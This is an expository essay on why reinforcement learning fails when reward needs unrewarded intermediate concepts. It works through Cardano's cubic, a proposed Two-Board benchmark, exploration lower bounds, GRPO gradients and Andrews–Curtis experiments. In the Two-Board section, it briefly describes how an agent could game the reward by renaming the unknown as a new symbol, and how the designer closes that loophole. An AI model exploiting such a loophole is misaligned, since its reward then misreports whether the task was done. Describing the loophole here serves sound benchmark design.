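# Why reinforcement learning struggles when reward can be reached only through intermediate concepts that earn no feedback

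## The problem, with the cubic equation as its example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own attempts instead of copying correct answers. It tries something, receives a number that measures how well the attempt went, and adjusts itself to make whatever led to high numbers more likely. Engineers use the method to train programs that play board games, steer robots and, more recently, write computer code and mathematical proofs.

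Reinforcement learning has particular trouble with problems that give a reward only at the end and require an intermediate concept that is neither rewarded nor mentioned in the problem statement. The usual example comes from sixteenth-century algebra. Some cubic equations with real coefficients have three real solutions, but writing those solutions with square roots and cube roots requires the square root of a negative number, which had no accepted meaning at the time. A learner rewarded only for finished solutions gets nothing for inventing such an object, and until it completes a solution, it has no way to tell the invention from nonsense.

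Researchers disagree about what would let a learner reach the reward. Some think the search takes too much computation without feedback along the way. Others hold that reinforcement learning only brings out what a model could already produce before that training. Still others think that an agent can make its own feedback as it goes, or that new concepts come from something other than reward. Judging between these views requires the field's vocabulary and a fairly exact idea of what the cubic example does and does not prove.

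### Agents, episodes and rewards

The learner, called the agent, acts in an environment that is always in some state, such as a position on a chessboard or the lines of algebra written so far. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent may receive a reward, which is a single number. One complete attempt is an episode. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each available action, and training adjusts the network to increase the average reward per episode. Together, the states, actions, transitions and rewards form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action.

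In reinforcement learning, reward can arrive often or rarely. A dense reward also credits partial progress, so an agent learning to walk might receive a little for every centimetre it covers. A sparse reward is zero except on rare events, usually complete success. An outcome reward scores only the finished answer, not the reasoning that led to it. For example, a language model may write two pages of reasoning about a mathematics problem and then receive a single score of 1 or 0 from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether the finished answer is correct.

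Outcome reward is often sparse, but it doesn't have to be. On easy sums, a policy receives it on almost every attempt. How sparse it is depends on the policy's chance of success. If reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward equals that chance. A policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success needs a thousand attempts, on average, to receive its first reward, and a policy with no chance of success never receives one.

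### What "sparse reward" runs together

The phrase "sparse reward" tends to cover three difficulties that have little to do with each other.

Rare success is only a minor problem for reinforcement learning if something measures progress. A robot that wanders at random in a large desert, and is rewarded only when it reaches one particular flag, will almost never get there. With an instrument that shows the distance to the flag, the task becomes easy, because every step that shortens the distance is worth repeating.

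Partial progress can be impossible to check. A bicycle lock with three dials opens at one setting in a thousand, and a setting with two dials right feels exactly like one with none right. A patient thief can still open it by trying every setting. With twenty dials, there are 10^20 settings and still no feedback on partial progress, so trying them all is no longer feasible.

An agent trying to open the lock with twenty dials knows every action it will need and lacks only the right order or combination. The cubic adds another difficulty, because the agent needs an object that is undefined in the language of the problem. An agent that follows the rules for real numbers can add, multiply and take roots indefinitely without obtaining √−121, because those rules give that expression no value. Such an object is an intermediate concept, an idea or notation that a solver needs to reach the solution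 but that isn't part of the problem as stated.

An agent with a scratchpad on which it can write any symbols can produce √−121 in a few keystrokes. Finding the missing concept then becomes a hard search problem, because the agent can just as easily write any other string, and nothing on the scratchpad shows which few strings would be useful to treat as numbers.

### Cardano's method

Gerolamo Cardano published the solution of the cubic in 1545, in his *Ars Magna*, after others had found the central trick. A shift of the unknown always removes the x² term, so it is enough to solve equations of the form

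x³ = px + q.

The trick is to write the one unknown as a sum of two, x = u + v. Sottile, in *Solving the Cubic Equation and Beyond*, calls this "an amazing idea", and it does look perverse, since the solver now has more unknowns than before. Cubing the sum gives

(u + v)³ = u³ + 3u²v + 3uv² + v³ = 3uv(u + v) + (u³ + v³).

Since u + v is x, this reads x³ = 3uv·x + (u³ + v³), which has the same shape as the equation to be solved. The two agree if

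3uv = p and u³ + v³ = q.

From the condition on the product, v = p/(3u). Put that into the condition on the cubes, multiply through by u³, and the result is

(u³)² − q·u³ + p³/27 = 0.

In terms of u this is an equation of degree six, and Sottile concedes that it may look like a step backwards. It is really a quadratic equation whose unknown is u³. The quadratic formula gives u³ and v³ as its two solutions, and adding the cube roots gives Cardano's formula:

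x = ∛(q/2 + √(q²/4 − p³/27)) + ∛(q/2 − √(q²/4 − p³/27)).

A number has three complex cube roots, so we need a rule for choosing among them. Janson (2010), in *Roots of polynomials of degrees 3 and 4*, shows that the two chosen cube roots must multiply to p/3 (he writes the equation with all terms on one side, so his p has the opposite sign). Three pairs satisfy this condition and give the three solutions.

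Suppose a learner working through this derivation earned points whenever the equation got simpler. It would lose points for splitting x into u + v, and again when the degree rose from three to six. It would gain points only when it noticed that u appears only as u³. Only someone who already knew where the early steps led could design a score that rewarded them.

For many cubics the formula uses only real numbers. Janson works through one of Cardano's own examples, x³ + 6x = 20, where the quantity under the square root is 108 and the formula gives ∛(10 + √108) + ∛(10 − √108). This equals 2, though that isn't obvious. But when q²/4 is smaller than p³/27, the formula requires the square root of a negative number. This happens exactly when the equation has three different real solutions.

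The equation x³ = 15x + 4 has the solution x = 4, since 4³ and 15·4 + 4 both equal 64. In the cubic formula, p/3 is 5 and q/2 is 2, so the quantity under the square root is 2² − 5³ = 4 − 125 = −121. No real number has a negative square, so a solver who uses only real numbers has to stop there, and might reasonably decide that the equation has no solution, as everyone did with x² = −1.

Suppose the solver carries on regardless and treats √−1, now written i, as a symbol that obeys ordinary algebra together with the rule i² = −1. Then u³ = 2 + 11i and v³ = 2 − 11i. A cube root of the first is 2 + i, since

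(2 + i)³ = 8 + 12i + 6i² + i³ = 8 + 12i − 6 − i = 2 + 11i,

and in the same way 2 − i is a cube root of 2 − 11i. Their product is 5, as it should be. So

x = (2 + i) + (2 − i) = 4.

The strange symbol cancels and leaves an ordinary number. The other two pairs of cube roots give the remaining solutions, −2 + √3 and −2 − √3.

Sottile finds the cube root 2 + i by playing with small numbers. The University of Utah's *Cubic Formula*, a set of course notes, simply states it and later acknowledges that finding the cube root is the main work. Neither derives it, because trying to extract the root by real algebra leads back to the original equation. If the unknown root is a + bi, the product condition makes a² + b² = 5, and the real part of the cube makes a³ − 3ab² = 2. Replacing b² with 5 − a² gives 4a³ − 15a = 2. Since x = 2a, this is x³ = 15x + 4 again, so the lucky guess a = 2 is equivalent to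 guessing x = 4.

For this reason the famous example is only an illustration. Any rational solution of x³ = 15x + 4 must be a whole number that divides 4, which leaves six candidates: 1, 2, 4 and their negatives. Trying them takes a minute and shows that 4 works. Dividing out that root leaves x² + 4x + 1 = 0, and the quadratic formula gives the other two. Cardano knew that 4 was a solution, according to *Complex and Unpredictable Cardano* (2008). An agent rewarded for correct solutions could earn full reward here by guessing and dividing, without ever using a complex number, even though the cubic formula uses them.

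### An equation that nobody can guess

The strict case is

x³ − 3x − 1 = 0.

At x = −2, −1, 0 and 2, the left side equals −3, 1, −1 and 1. It changes sign three times, so the equation has three real solutions. Any rational solution would have to be 1 or −1, but the left side equals −3 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1. The equation therefore has no rational solutions, and the cubic cannot be factored into simpler polynomials with rational coefficients.

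With p = 3 and q = 1, the quantity under the square root is 1/4 − 1 = −3/4, and Cardano's formula gives

x = ∛(1/2 + √(−3/4)) + ∛(1/2 − √(−3/4)),

where the two cube roots must multiply to 1. This time no tidy cube root turns up to make the square root of the negative number disappear. The three values are roughly 1.879, −0.347 and −1.532, all perfectly real, and the expression for them has √(−3/4) stuck inside it.

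Mathematicians long hoped for a formula that would avoid complex numbers, until Pierre Wantzel proved in 1843 that some cubics have none. This case is called *casus irreducibilis*, Latin for "the irreducible case". If a cubic polynomial with rational coefficients has three real roots, none of them rational, then you cannot express any of its roots from rational numbers using only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and real radicals. MathWorld's *Casus Irreducibilis* gives this list of operations. Janson states the theorem in terms of number systems. If you start with the rational numbers and repeatedly enlarge the system by adding a real number some power of which is already in it, you never reach a root of the cubic, however many steps you take.

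There is no solution among the real expressions, so a learner that searches only there will fail however long it runs and however much computing power it has.

The proof for this equation is short. If r is one root, the other two are 2 − r² and r² − r − 2, so any number system that contains one root contains all three. Suppose a chain of real systems did reach a root. We can split the chain so that each step adds a root of prime order, such as a square root, a cube root or a fifth root. At the step where a root of the equation first appears, the enlargement must have degree three, because the equation has degree three and had no root in the system before. That step therefore added a real cube root and nothing more. The enlarged system now contains all three roots of the cubic and is just big enough to hold them. By a rule of Galois theory, the study of the symmetries among an equation's roots,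 if such a system contains one cube root of a number that had none before, it contains all three. But two of the three cube roots of a real number are not real, which contradicts the assumption that the system contains only real numbers.

PlanetMath's *proof of casus irreducibilis for real fields* shows more generally that if a polynomial does not factor and all its roots are real, real radicals can express a root only when the degree is a power of two. Its example, x³ − 3x + 1, has the same roots as the equation here, but with opposite signs.

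The theorem still allows two ways to find the roots without complex numbers. A solver can trap a root between two numbers and keep halving the gap to get as many decimals as they like. The other way is trigonometric, and François Viète found it in the sixteenth century, as an article from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) recounts. For any angle θ, the number x = 2cos θ satisfies x³ − 3x = 2cos 3θ, so it is enough to find an angle with 2cos 3θ = 1, such as 3θ = 60°. The roots are 2cos 20°, 2cos 140° and 2cos 260°, all written without imaginary numbers. The equation therefore needs complex numbers only if the answer has to be in radicals. In the trigonometric solution, though, the cosine is itself an intermediate concept, since angles don't appear in the equation either.

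### The Two-Board Problem

The Two-Board Problem turns this algebra into a training environment for artificial agents. It is meant to test, with a clear pass or fail, whether an agent can construct a concept that its environment does not contain.

The agent works on two boards. The Real board holds mathematical expressions, and a formal grammar determines which expressions and operations are legal. The Imaginary board is a scratchpad where the agent can write any string of characters, and no rule governs what the strings mean. All reward comes from the Real board.

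In the language of Markov decision processes, the state consists of the contents of both boards, together with a count of the steps so far and a list of the solutions already found. The agent has four kinds of action:

- It can apply one of the grammar's operations to the Real board.
- It can write whatever it likes on the Imaginary board.
- It can carry something across, by replacing a symbol on the Real board with an expression from the scratchpad, provided that the expression satisfies the Real board's grammar.
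- It can end the episode with a declaration, for instance that the equation has no solution of the required kind.

The environment is deterministic. The agent earns a positive reward when it substitutes a solution and the Real board reduces to 0 = 0. At the end of the episode, it receives a further reward that depends on whether its answer is correct and complete, and it gets the full amount only if it has found every root.

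In a successful episode for x³ − 3x − 1 = 0, the agent might write x = u + v on the scratchpad, derive the conditions uv = 1 and u³ + v³ = 1, and arrive at u³ = 1/2 + s and v³ = 1/2 − s, where s stands for the undefined √(−3/4). It would then carry u + v over to the Real board and multiply out. The cubes add up to 1, the mixed terms add up to 3x, and everything cancels. The designer stresses that the s terms disappear whatever s is. That is true for the sum of the cubes, but uv = 1 holds only if (1/2 + s)(1/2 − s) = 1, which forces s² = −3/4. The agent therefore doesn't need to know what s is, but it does have to accept the rule that s² = −3/4.

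The option to declare an equation unsolvable is meant for higher degrees. Formulas in radicals exist for every equation up to degree four. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no general formula exists for degree five, although some equations of that degree, such as x⁵ = 2, are solvable. An agent that has practised only on quadratics, cubics and quartics has therefore never earned a reward for declaring an equation unsolvable, and it gets no indication of when that changes.

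How much the test proves depends on the grammar of the Real board, and the published description of that grammar needs some correction. In the standard version, the board can only add, subtract, multiply and divide rational numbers, which produces only more rational numbers. It therefore cannot solve even x² = 2, although the designer treats quadratic equations as routine for it. For the claim about cubics to hold as intended, the board must also allow real radicals, such as square roots of non-negative numbers and cube roots of any real number. It can then solve every quadratic with real solutions, find the real root of every cubic that has only one, and solve any cubic with a rational root by dividing that root out. The only cubics it cannot solve are those of the irreducible case.

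The board must also exclude cosines, which would allow Viète's solution, and any ready-made command that returns "the second root of this polynomial". Decimal approximations must not count as answers. The example implementation is built on SymPy, a computer algebra library that has both such commands and complex numbers, so anyone who runs the test has to make sure that the agent can't reach either.

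The rule for carrying expressions across also causes trouble. If only expressions made of real radicals may cross, the answer can't reach the Real board, because by the theorem no such expression for the root exists. (The problem doesn't show up with x³ = 15x + 4, because only the number 4 has to cross in the end.) The designer can fix the problem by letting i cross as a symbol with no assigned meaning on the Real board. The board must then accept new symbols, each with a rule such as s² = −3/4, and calculate with them formally. The permitted rules need a limit, because otherwise the agent could introduce a symbol t with the rule t³ = 3t + 1, substitute it for x, see the board reduce to 0 = 0, and collect the reward for merely renaming the unknown. Restricting the rules to pure powers, where some power of the new symbol equals an expression already on hand, prevents this and matches what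 mathematicians mean by a solution in radicals.

With this repair, the environment accepts "a new symbol and the value of one of its powers" as a legal move, so the agent no longer has to discover that numbers can be introduced this way. That was a good part of the discovery in the sixteenth century. A fair version of the test would have to specify how much of this is allowed at the outset, because that determines how much is left for the agent to invent. Even when the move is allowed, the agent has to find u + v and the right power rules among everything else it could write, and it gets no reward until they all fit together. The example environment takes about 500 lines of Python, and its designer reports having no idea how to build an agent that solves it.

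## The view that search without feedback costs too much to succeed

A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has 10^10 possible settings, and a thief may have to try them all if nothing happens until every dial is right. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief needs at most ten tries per dial, or 100 in all. More generally, with K choices at each of H steps, finding the correct sequence takes up to K^H tries if only the full sequence is checked, but at most K × H if every step is checked.

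A computer making a million tries a second can get through the silent lock's ten billion combinations in under three hours. With twenty dials, the same computer would need about three million years, while the clicking lock would need 200 tries instead of 100. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more dials in the same time.

The case against blind search rests on this growth. On this view, solving the cubic is like opening a combination lock with many dials, where each step of Cardano's method is one dial and there is no reward until the whole solution is finished.

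### Lower bounds on the number of attempts

Exploration theory studies how many episodes a learner needs before it finds a good policy. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved an exponential lower bound on this number. For any learning algorithm, any number of steps H and any number of actions K from two upwards, there is a task on which even c·K^H/ε² episodes leave the algorithm with at least a one-in-three chance of failing to find a policy within ε of the best, where c is a constant and ε is a small margin of error. The task has only 2H states, and the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

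The bound depends on the agent not seeing which state it is in. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) contains a lock of this kind (a POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees the state only partly). The lock has an unknown sequence of correct actions and two hidden states, one good and one bad, that look the same to the agent. The number of episodes needed to guess the sequence grows exponentially with its length. If the agent could tell the two states apart, it would notice its first mistake at once and could work out the sequence one action at a time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that theorists had already solved exploration for problems with few, visible states.

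*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a lock in which each state can show any of an exponentially large set of observations. The learner will probably never see the same observation twice, so it can't work out where it is or when it left the right path. This lock resembles written mathematics more closely than hidden states seem to. In algebra, the solver can see every line on the page but has usually never seen that exact line before, and nothing about the line marks it as progress.

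A learner can need exponentially many episodes even when it starts with a good description of every state. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a learner that has a short list of numerical features for each state, where some weighted sum of the features picks out the best action everywhere by a clear margin. The result holds even if the learner knows exactly what each action does and only the reward is unknown. The learner doesn't know the weights, and it gets no useful evidence about them until it happens on the reward. Learning by imitation can take exponentially fewer episodes on the same problems, because an expert's example shows which actions to take.

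### How the learning signal vanishes

These theorems are about the number of attempts. The update rule shows what happens to a neural network during those attempts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup for language models, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, the reward is zero at every intermediate step, and a score arrives at the end.

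Write y for a complete attempt and π(y) for the probability that the policy produces it. The reward R(y) is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. The success rate p is then the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible attempts. To improve the policy, training follows the gradient of p, written ∇p, which is the direction in the network's parameters that raises p fastest. Because ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y),

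∇p = average of R(y)·∇log π(y) over the policy's own attempts.

The term ∇log π(y) is the score function, the direction that makes attempt y more likely. Failed attempts have R = 0 and drop out of the average. Successful ones make up a fraction p of all attempts, so

∇p = p × (average of ∇log π(y) over successful attempts).

A policy that succeeds once in a million attempts therefore has a gradient equal to one millionth of the average score function over its successes. If it never succeeds, the gradient is zero.

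Actual training has only a sample of attempts to go on, and most samples contain no success. Yang and colleagues name two methods that dominate current training of language models, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO makes several attempts at the same problem and gives attempt i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

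The advantage measures how much better an attempt did than expected, and it sets the size and direction of the update. When all attempts fail or all succeed, every rᵢ equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

In a group of 16 with exactly one success, the mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16. The successful attempt gets an advantage of √15, about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. So a lone success does produce a strong update. The difficulty is that with p = 10^-6 the chance of any success among 16 attempts is

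1 − (1 − 10^-6)^16 ≈ 0.000016,

or about one group in 62,500. A run that processes 64 groups per update would go through nearly a thousand updates, and a million attempts, to expect a single informative group. More than a third of such runs would see none at all.

If none of a policy's sampled attempts succeed, the policy is behind a zero-reward barrier, and the outcome reward does not change it. Its parameters may still drift, because many methods add a bonus for randomness or a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, but this drift is unrelated to the problem the policy is failing to solve.

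We can also measure the shortage in bits. A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise carries on average

−p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits.

When the probability of success p is 1/2, the reward provides an average of one bit of information per episode. At p = 10^-6 it provides about 0.00002 bits, so the learner needs about 47,000 episodes to get one bit. The combination of the ten-dial lock contains about 33 bits, and the first random try yields about 3.5 billionths of a bit. Someone who reads the combination aloud gives all 33 bits at once. Similarly, a student can learn Cardano's method in an afternoon because a textbook states the steps directly.

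### Parity: frequent reward and still no signal

The signal can vanish even when reward is common. In the parity problem, the input is a row of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and S is a secret set of positions in that row. The correct answer is the product of the numbers at those positions. A learner that guesses is right, and so rewarded, about half the time.

Suppose a network answers +1 with probability (1 + f(x))/2, where x is the input and f(x) lies between −1 and 1. If the secret parity h(x) gives the correct answer, the expected reward is (1 + average of h(x)f(x))/2. Let g(x) be the rate at which f(x) changes with one of the network's parameters. The gradient for that parameter is half the average of h(x)g(x), which measures how strongly g correlates with the secret parity.

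There are 2^n possible secret sets. Their parities are uncorrelated, and every function of n bits is a weighted sum of them, so the squared resemblances of g to all 2^n parities add up to the average of g². If every set is equally likely to be the secret one, the expected squared resemblance of g to the secret set's parity is 1/2^n of that total. With 50 positions, the typical gradient is about 3 × 10^-8 of the typical size of g, which is roughly the rounding error of the 32-bit arithmetic often used to train networks. Detecting it above the sampling noise would take around 10^15 examples.

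Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved the corresponding result in 2017 for supervised learning, where the learner receives the correct answers instead of a reward. The gradient depends on the secret set through the same average of h(x)g(x), so this obstacle is the same with correct answers as with outcome reward.

Unlike the lock, the parity problem supplies enough information to find S. Each example with its answer gives one equation about which positions belong to S, and slightly more than 50 examples are usually enough to determine the set by Gaussian elimination. Gradient descent makes very poor use of the same examples. So if a learner stalls on the cubic, its experience may still have contained something to learn from.

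Supervising intermediate parities removes the obstacle. Suppose the secret set has 25 members, and the teacher also gives the running product after each member. Each running product differs from the one before by a single factor, so the learner only has to find which of 50 positions supplied it. That takes at most 25 × 50 = 1,250 comparisons, whereas the original problem had 2^50 candidates. Wies, Levine and Shashua showed in 2022 that this kind of supervision lets networks that predict sequences learn tasks they cannot learn from final answers alone. But only a teacher who already knows the secret set can write down the running products, so nobody could have given Cardano's predecessors the same kind of help.

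### When failed attempts teach nothing

A learner that has had no successes might still learn from its failures, depending on how much information from each failure the algorithm keeps. In *Counterexamples to RL approaches blending search and learning for problem-solving*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers constructed three problems that are easy to solve but on which common learning methods learn almost nothing from failure.

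Pinon and colleagues' clearest example is a toy version of theorem proving. The prover makes n binary choices, which must match a secret word of n bits. The proof then splits into n small pieces, each of which checks one bit. Anyone who looked at the pieces after one failed proof would know every wrong bit and could succeed on the second attempt. But the learning algorithm merges the results into a single value, which is 1 if all the pieces are provable and 0 otherwise. It provably needs at least 2^(n−1) steps on average, or about nine quintillion for a 64-bit word.

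The other two examples use logical puzzles in which the solver has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Pinon and colleagues combine K puzzles of K variables each into one large puzzle. The first K decisions each set a crucial variable from a different small puzzle, and one wrong value makes the whole attempt fail. Solving the puzzles separately would be quick, but a learner that judges each position by the positions it leads to gets feedback only on the whole bundle, so it needs at least 2^(K−1) attempts on average. For 100 puzzles with 100 variables each, that is 2^99 attempts. The same lower bound applies to Hindsight Experience Replay, a method that treats whatever state an attempt reached as if it had been the goal, because every failed attempt in this set-up ends in the same state.

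Pinon and colleagues acknowledge that these proofs concern simplified versions of the algorithms. They believe the weakness extends to PPO and to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, but they haven't proved it. The problem they describe does arise with the cubic, where a failed derivation gets a final score of zero whether the cause was the substitution, a slip in the algebra or the refusal to take a forbidden root.

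### The Andrews–Curtis experiments

The best experimental evidence comes from a puzzle in group theory. A position consists of two words in the letters x and y and their inverses, and a letter next to its own inverse cancels. The solver may multiply one word by the other or by the other's inverse, or put a letter in front of a word and that letter's inverse behind it. The aim is to reduce one word to x and the other to y. The Andrews–Curtis conjecture, stated in 1965, is that this is always possible if setting both words equal to the identity makes every word in x and y equal the identity. Nobody has proved or refuted it.

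Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Math Problems Hard for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the puzzle into a training environment. They used 1,190 starting positions from the Miller–Schupp series, a family that contains many possible counterexamples to the conjecture. The agent has 12 basic moves, so there are more than 10^21 sequences of 20 moves, and some solutions take hundreds of moves. A move that solves the puzzle earns 1,000, and every other move incurs a penalty equal to the combined length of the two words, capped at ten. Because of the cap, all positions longer than ten letters carry the same penalty, so the agent learns nothing about its progress until it is nearly finished. The team notes that better intermediate rewards would help but are hard to design for this problem.

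The team compared PPO with two conventional searches, each allowed to visit a million positions per puzzle. Breadth-first search tries all short sequences of moves before longer ones and ignores how promising a position looks. Greedy search always continues from the shortest position found so far. A follow-up, *The Two-Hump Problem* (Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues, 2026), gave both greedy search and PPO a more powerful move called substitution. This move inserts one word into the other at a point where letters cancel, which combines many basic moves into one.

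| Method | Moves available | Puzzles solved, of 1,190 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, 1 million positions | Basic | 278 |
| Greedy search, 1 million positions | Basic | 533 |
| PPO, episodes of 200 moves | Basic | 431 |
| Greedy search, 10,000 positions | Substitution | 604 |
| Greedy search, 1 million positions | Substitution | 640 |
| Greedy search, 10 million positions | Substitution | 640 |
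| PPO, best of five runs | Substitution | 591 |
| PPO with extra training puzzles, best runs | Substitution | 610 |

(Fagan and colleagues give 457 as the earlier PPO score; the table has 431, from the preprint of February 2025.)

Word length is a crude measure of progress, but using it to guide the search nearly doubled the number of solved puzzles, from 278 to 533. It can also be misleading, as the degree of the cubic was. Shehper and colleagues found solutions to two puzzles that their greedy search had missed, and in both the words first had to grow, from 17 and 19 letters to 29 and 30. PPO found these solutions after the team lengthened its episodes in stages from 200 moves to 1,200, so that it would train on easier puzzles first. With episodes of fixed length, it solved no puzzles that greedy search had missed.

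More computing power soon stopped helping. With substitution moves, Fagan and colleagues raised the search limit from 10,000 positions to a million and solved 36 more puzzles. Raising it to ten million solved no more, leaving 550 unsolved. They call this a two-hump distribution, since nearly every puzzle is either easy or out of reach. The same split appeared when they listed 213,946 positions of up to 19 letters. This is close to the worst case for a learner, because its attempts at a puzzle tend either all to succeed or all to fail, and a method like GRPO makes no update in either case.

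People usually make puzzles of medium difficulty by scrambling the solution, as with a Rubik's cube. When Fagan and colleagues tried this, greedy search solved the puzzles at once. Scrambling a known hard position instead gave puzzles that the search only reduced to that same position. They therefore had to train a second program to disguise solvable puzzles. Even with the best extra data, PPO solved only 610 puzzles, up from 591, and never solved one that their greedy search hadn't.

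The results fit the view that search without feedback requires too much computation to succeed, but they don't cleanly measure how much it requires. If the conjecture is false, some of the 550 remaining puzzles may have no solution, and feedback wouldn't help with those. Other positions are solvable but are known to need superexponentially many basic moves. The puzzle also never requires an undefined object, since every basic move is available from the start, so it tests long search under weak feedback but not the invention of a concept like √−1.

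The substitution move comes closest to such a concept. With it, a greedy search limited to 614 positions solved as many puzzles as the old search had with a million. People chose this move, whereas Shehper and colleagues had tried to find useful compound moves automatically, by collecting sequences that often appeared in PPO's solutions. They describe the improvement from that attempt as rather modest.

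### The Two-Board designer's case against each method

The Two-Board Problem's designer argues that each of the standard methods fails on it. On this argument, adding computing power doesn't help, because every string on the scratchpad creates new possible substitutions into the Real board, so the available actions multiply along with the states. The designer makes the same objection to program synthesis, which searches for a program that produces the answer, and to evolutionary methods, which mutate and recombine candidates.

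Curiosity-driven exploration rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. It doesn't show which branches to abandon, and a scratchpad that accepts any string always has more unfamiliar states to reach. Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method in AlphaZero, needs an estimate of how promising an unfinished position is, and nobody has one for a half-written page of algebra. Gradient descent needs a smooth measure of error, which the Real board provides only in places and the scratchpad doesn't provide at all. Numerical approximation produces decimals, which the Real board doesn't accept as answers. Reinforcement learning and Bayesian updating could work in principle, but the rewards come so rarely that the agent would revise its policy or hypotheses too slowly to be useful.

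The designer raises a different objection to neural networks. Current language models have been trained on text about complex numbers, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the model had discovered anything. Geometric deep learning builds known symmetries into a network, which would give the agent part of what it is supposed to find.

The designer reports no experiments with any of these methods. Most of the objections are that the options multiply and no feedback shows which to keep. The objection to language models concerns whether the test would be fair, not whether they could solve it. The designer also accepts that some computable heuristic must exist, since Cardano and his successors found the solution, and guesses that it involves symmetry.

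### Problems with structure

Defenders of reinforcement learning reply that the exponential bounds apply to problems without exploitable structure, and that mathematics is full of structure. The form of the theorems supports them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that every algorithm fails on some problem, which is much weaker than proving that there is a single problem on which all algorithms fail. Such a bound cannot show that a particular cubic is hard. Pinon and colleagues similarly concede that modern solvers for formulas like their logical puzzles easily exploit the fact that the large puzzle is made of independent small ones.

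Search can need far fewer episodes when the problem has the right structure. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also give an algorithm whose number of episodes grows as M·K²·H⁶/ε³, times the logarithm of the number of candidate functions it considers, where M is the number of hidden states at each step. With ten actions, doubling H from 10 to 20 multiplies H⁶ by 64 and K^H by ten billion. The algorithm requires that actions have fixed results and that the current observation is enough to predict the future reward of each action. One of its candidate functions must also make that prediction correctly. This last condition is hard to meet for the cubic, because the learner would need a candidate that already assigns the right value to writing down the square root of a negative number.

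Du and colleagues give the pessimists their best answer to the argument that mathematics has structure. They criticise earlier lower bounds for relying on unstructured problems, and their own bound holds for problems with plenty of structure, including good features and known rules. Optimists therefore need to say which structure a learner can use before its first reward. Some failures may also have a simpler cause. In *Why Reinforcement Learning Struggles with Expression Simplification*, Shuhailo, Chvalovsky and Pevný show theoretically that a badly designed reward could be one reason reinforcement learning does poorly at simplifying expressions.

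The theorems of Du and colleagues also bound the number of episodes, not the amount of computation, and they assume that the learner doesn't know the reward. In algebra, an agent can know both the rules and the test for success. It can then check any candidate answer by substituting it into the equation, so finding the right one takes computing time but no episodes.

The cubic from the previous section shows how little time that might be. Suppose that the agent may introduce a symbol by stating one of its powers. Then a root of x³ − 3x − 1 = 0 fits into three short formulas:

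s² = −3/4, u³ = 1/2 + s, x = u + 1/u.

This is Cardano's solution with v written as 1/u. A program could search for it with the template

s² = a, u³ = b + cs, x = du + e/u,

and try for each of the five constants every fraction whose numerator and denominator are no larger than 4. There are 23 such fractions, counting zero and the negative ones, so the program has 23^5, or about 6.4 million, combinations to test. An ordinary computer can get through that without any learning, any intermediate reward or any idea of what s means.

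The template supplies nearly all of the solution, however. Typed out, the three formulas take 24 characters, and an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 6 × 10^40 strings of that length. Whoever wrote the template knew to put a square root inside a cube root and to add a reciprocal, which is most of Cardano's method. Blind search takes little compute once someone has supplied the right form of answer, just as greedy search did once mathematicians had supplied the substitution move. Without that form, the agent's problem is much closer to the twenty-dial lock. A language model falls between these cases, because its training text may lead it to propose such forms far more often than chance would. How much compute the search takes then depends on the model's coverage, the probability it gives to good answers before reinforcement learning begins.

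## The view that reinforcement learning reaches only what the base model can already produce

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text, including much published mathematics, but has not yet done any reinforcement learning. On this view, pretraining supplies the concepts and reinforcement learning only makes the successful ones more frequent. Reinforcement learning could get a model that writes √−121 once in a thousand attempts to write it every time, but it could not help a model that never writes it.

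Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier scores finished answers to problems in mathematics or programming. Researchers give a model the same problems before and after this training and compare which ones it can solve.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

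pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with p = 0.001 and one with p = 10^-9 both nearly always fail on a single attempt, so a test that allows only one attempt can hardly distinguish them. With 1,024 attempts, the first model has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, while the second has about a one-in-a-million chance.

If reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent, the trained model should lead when k is small and the base model should catch up as k grows. If training has made new problems solvable, the trained model should keep its lead.

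Lucky guesses complicate the comparison. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one of these numbers at random has p = 0.001, so it reaches the same 64%.

### Coverage and prediction loss

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define coverage formally. Let π(y|x) be the probability of answer y to question x in a reference distribution, such as the pretraining data or an expert's answers, and let π̂(y|x) be the model's probability for the same answer. Draw a question at random, then draw an answer from the reference. The coverage profile is

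Cov_N = probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N.

Cov_N is the share of reference answers that the model produces at least N times less often than the reference does, where N is the number of attempts allowed. Despite the name, a low value is good. Suppose the reference gives a certain answer half the time and the model gives it once in 2,000 attempts. The model produces that answer 1,000 times less often, so it counts as missed for N = 100 but not for N = 10,000.

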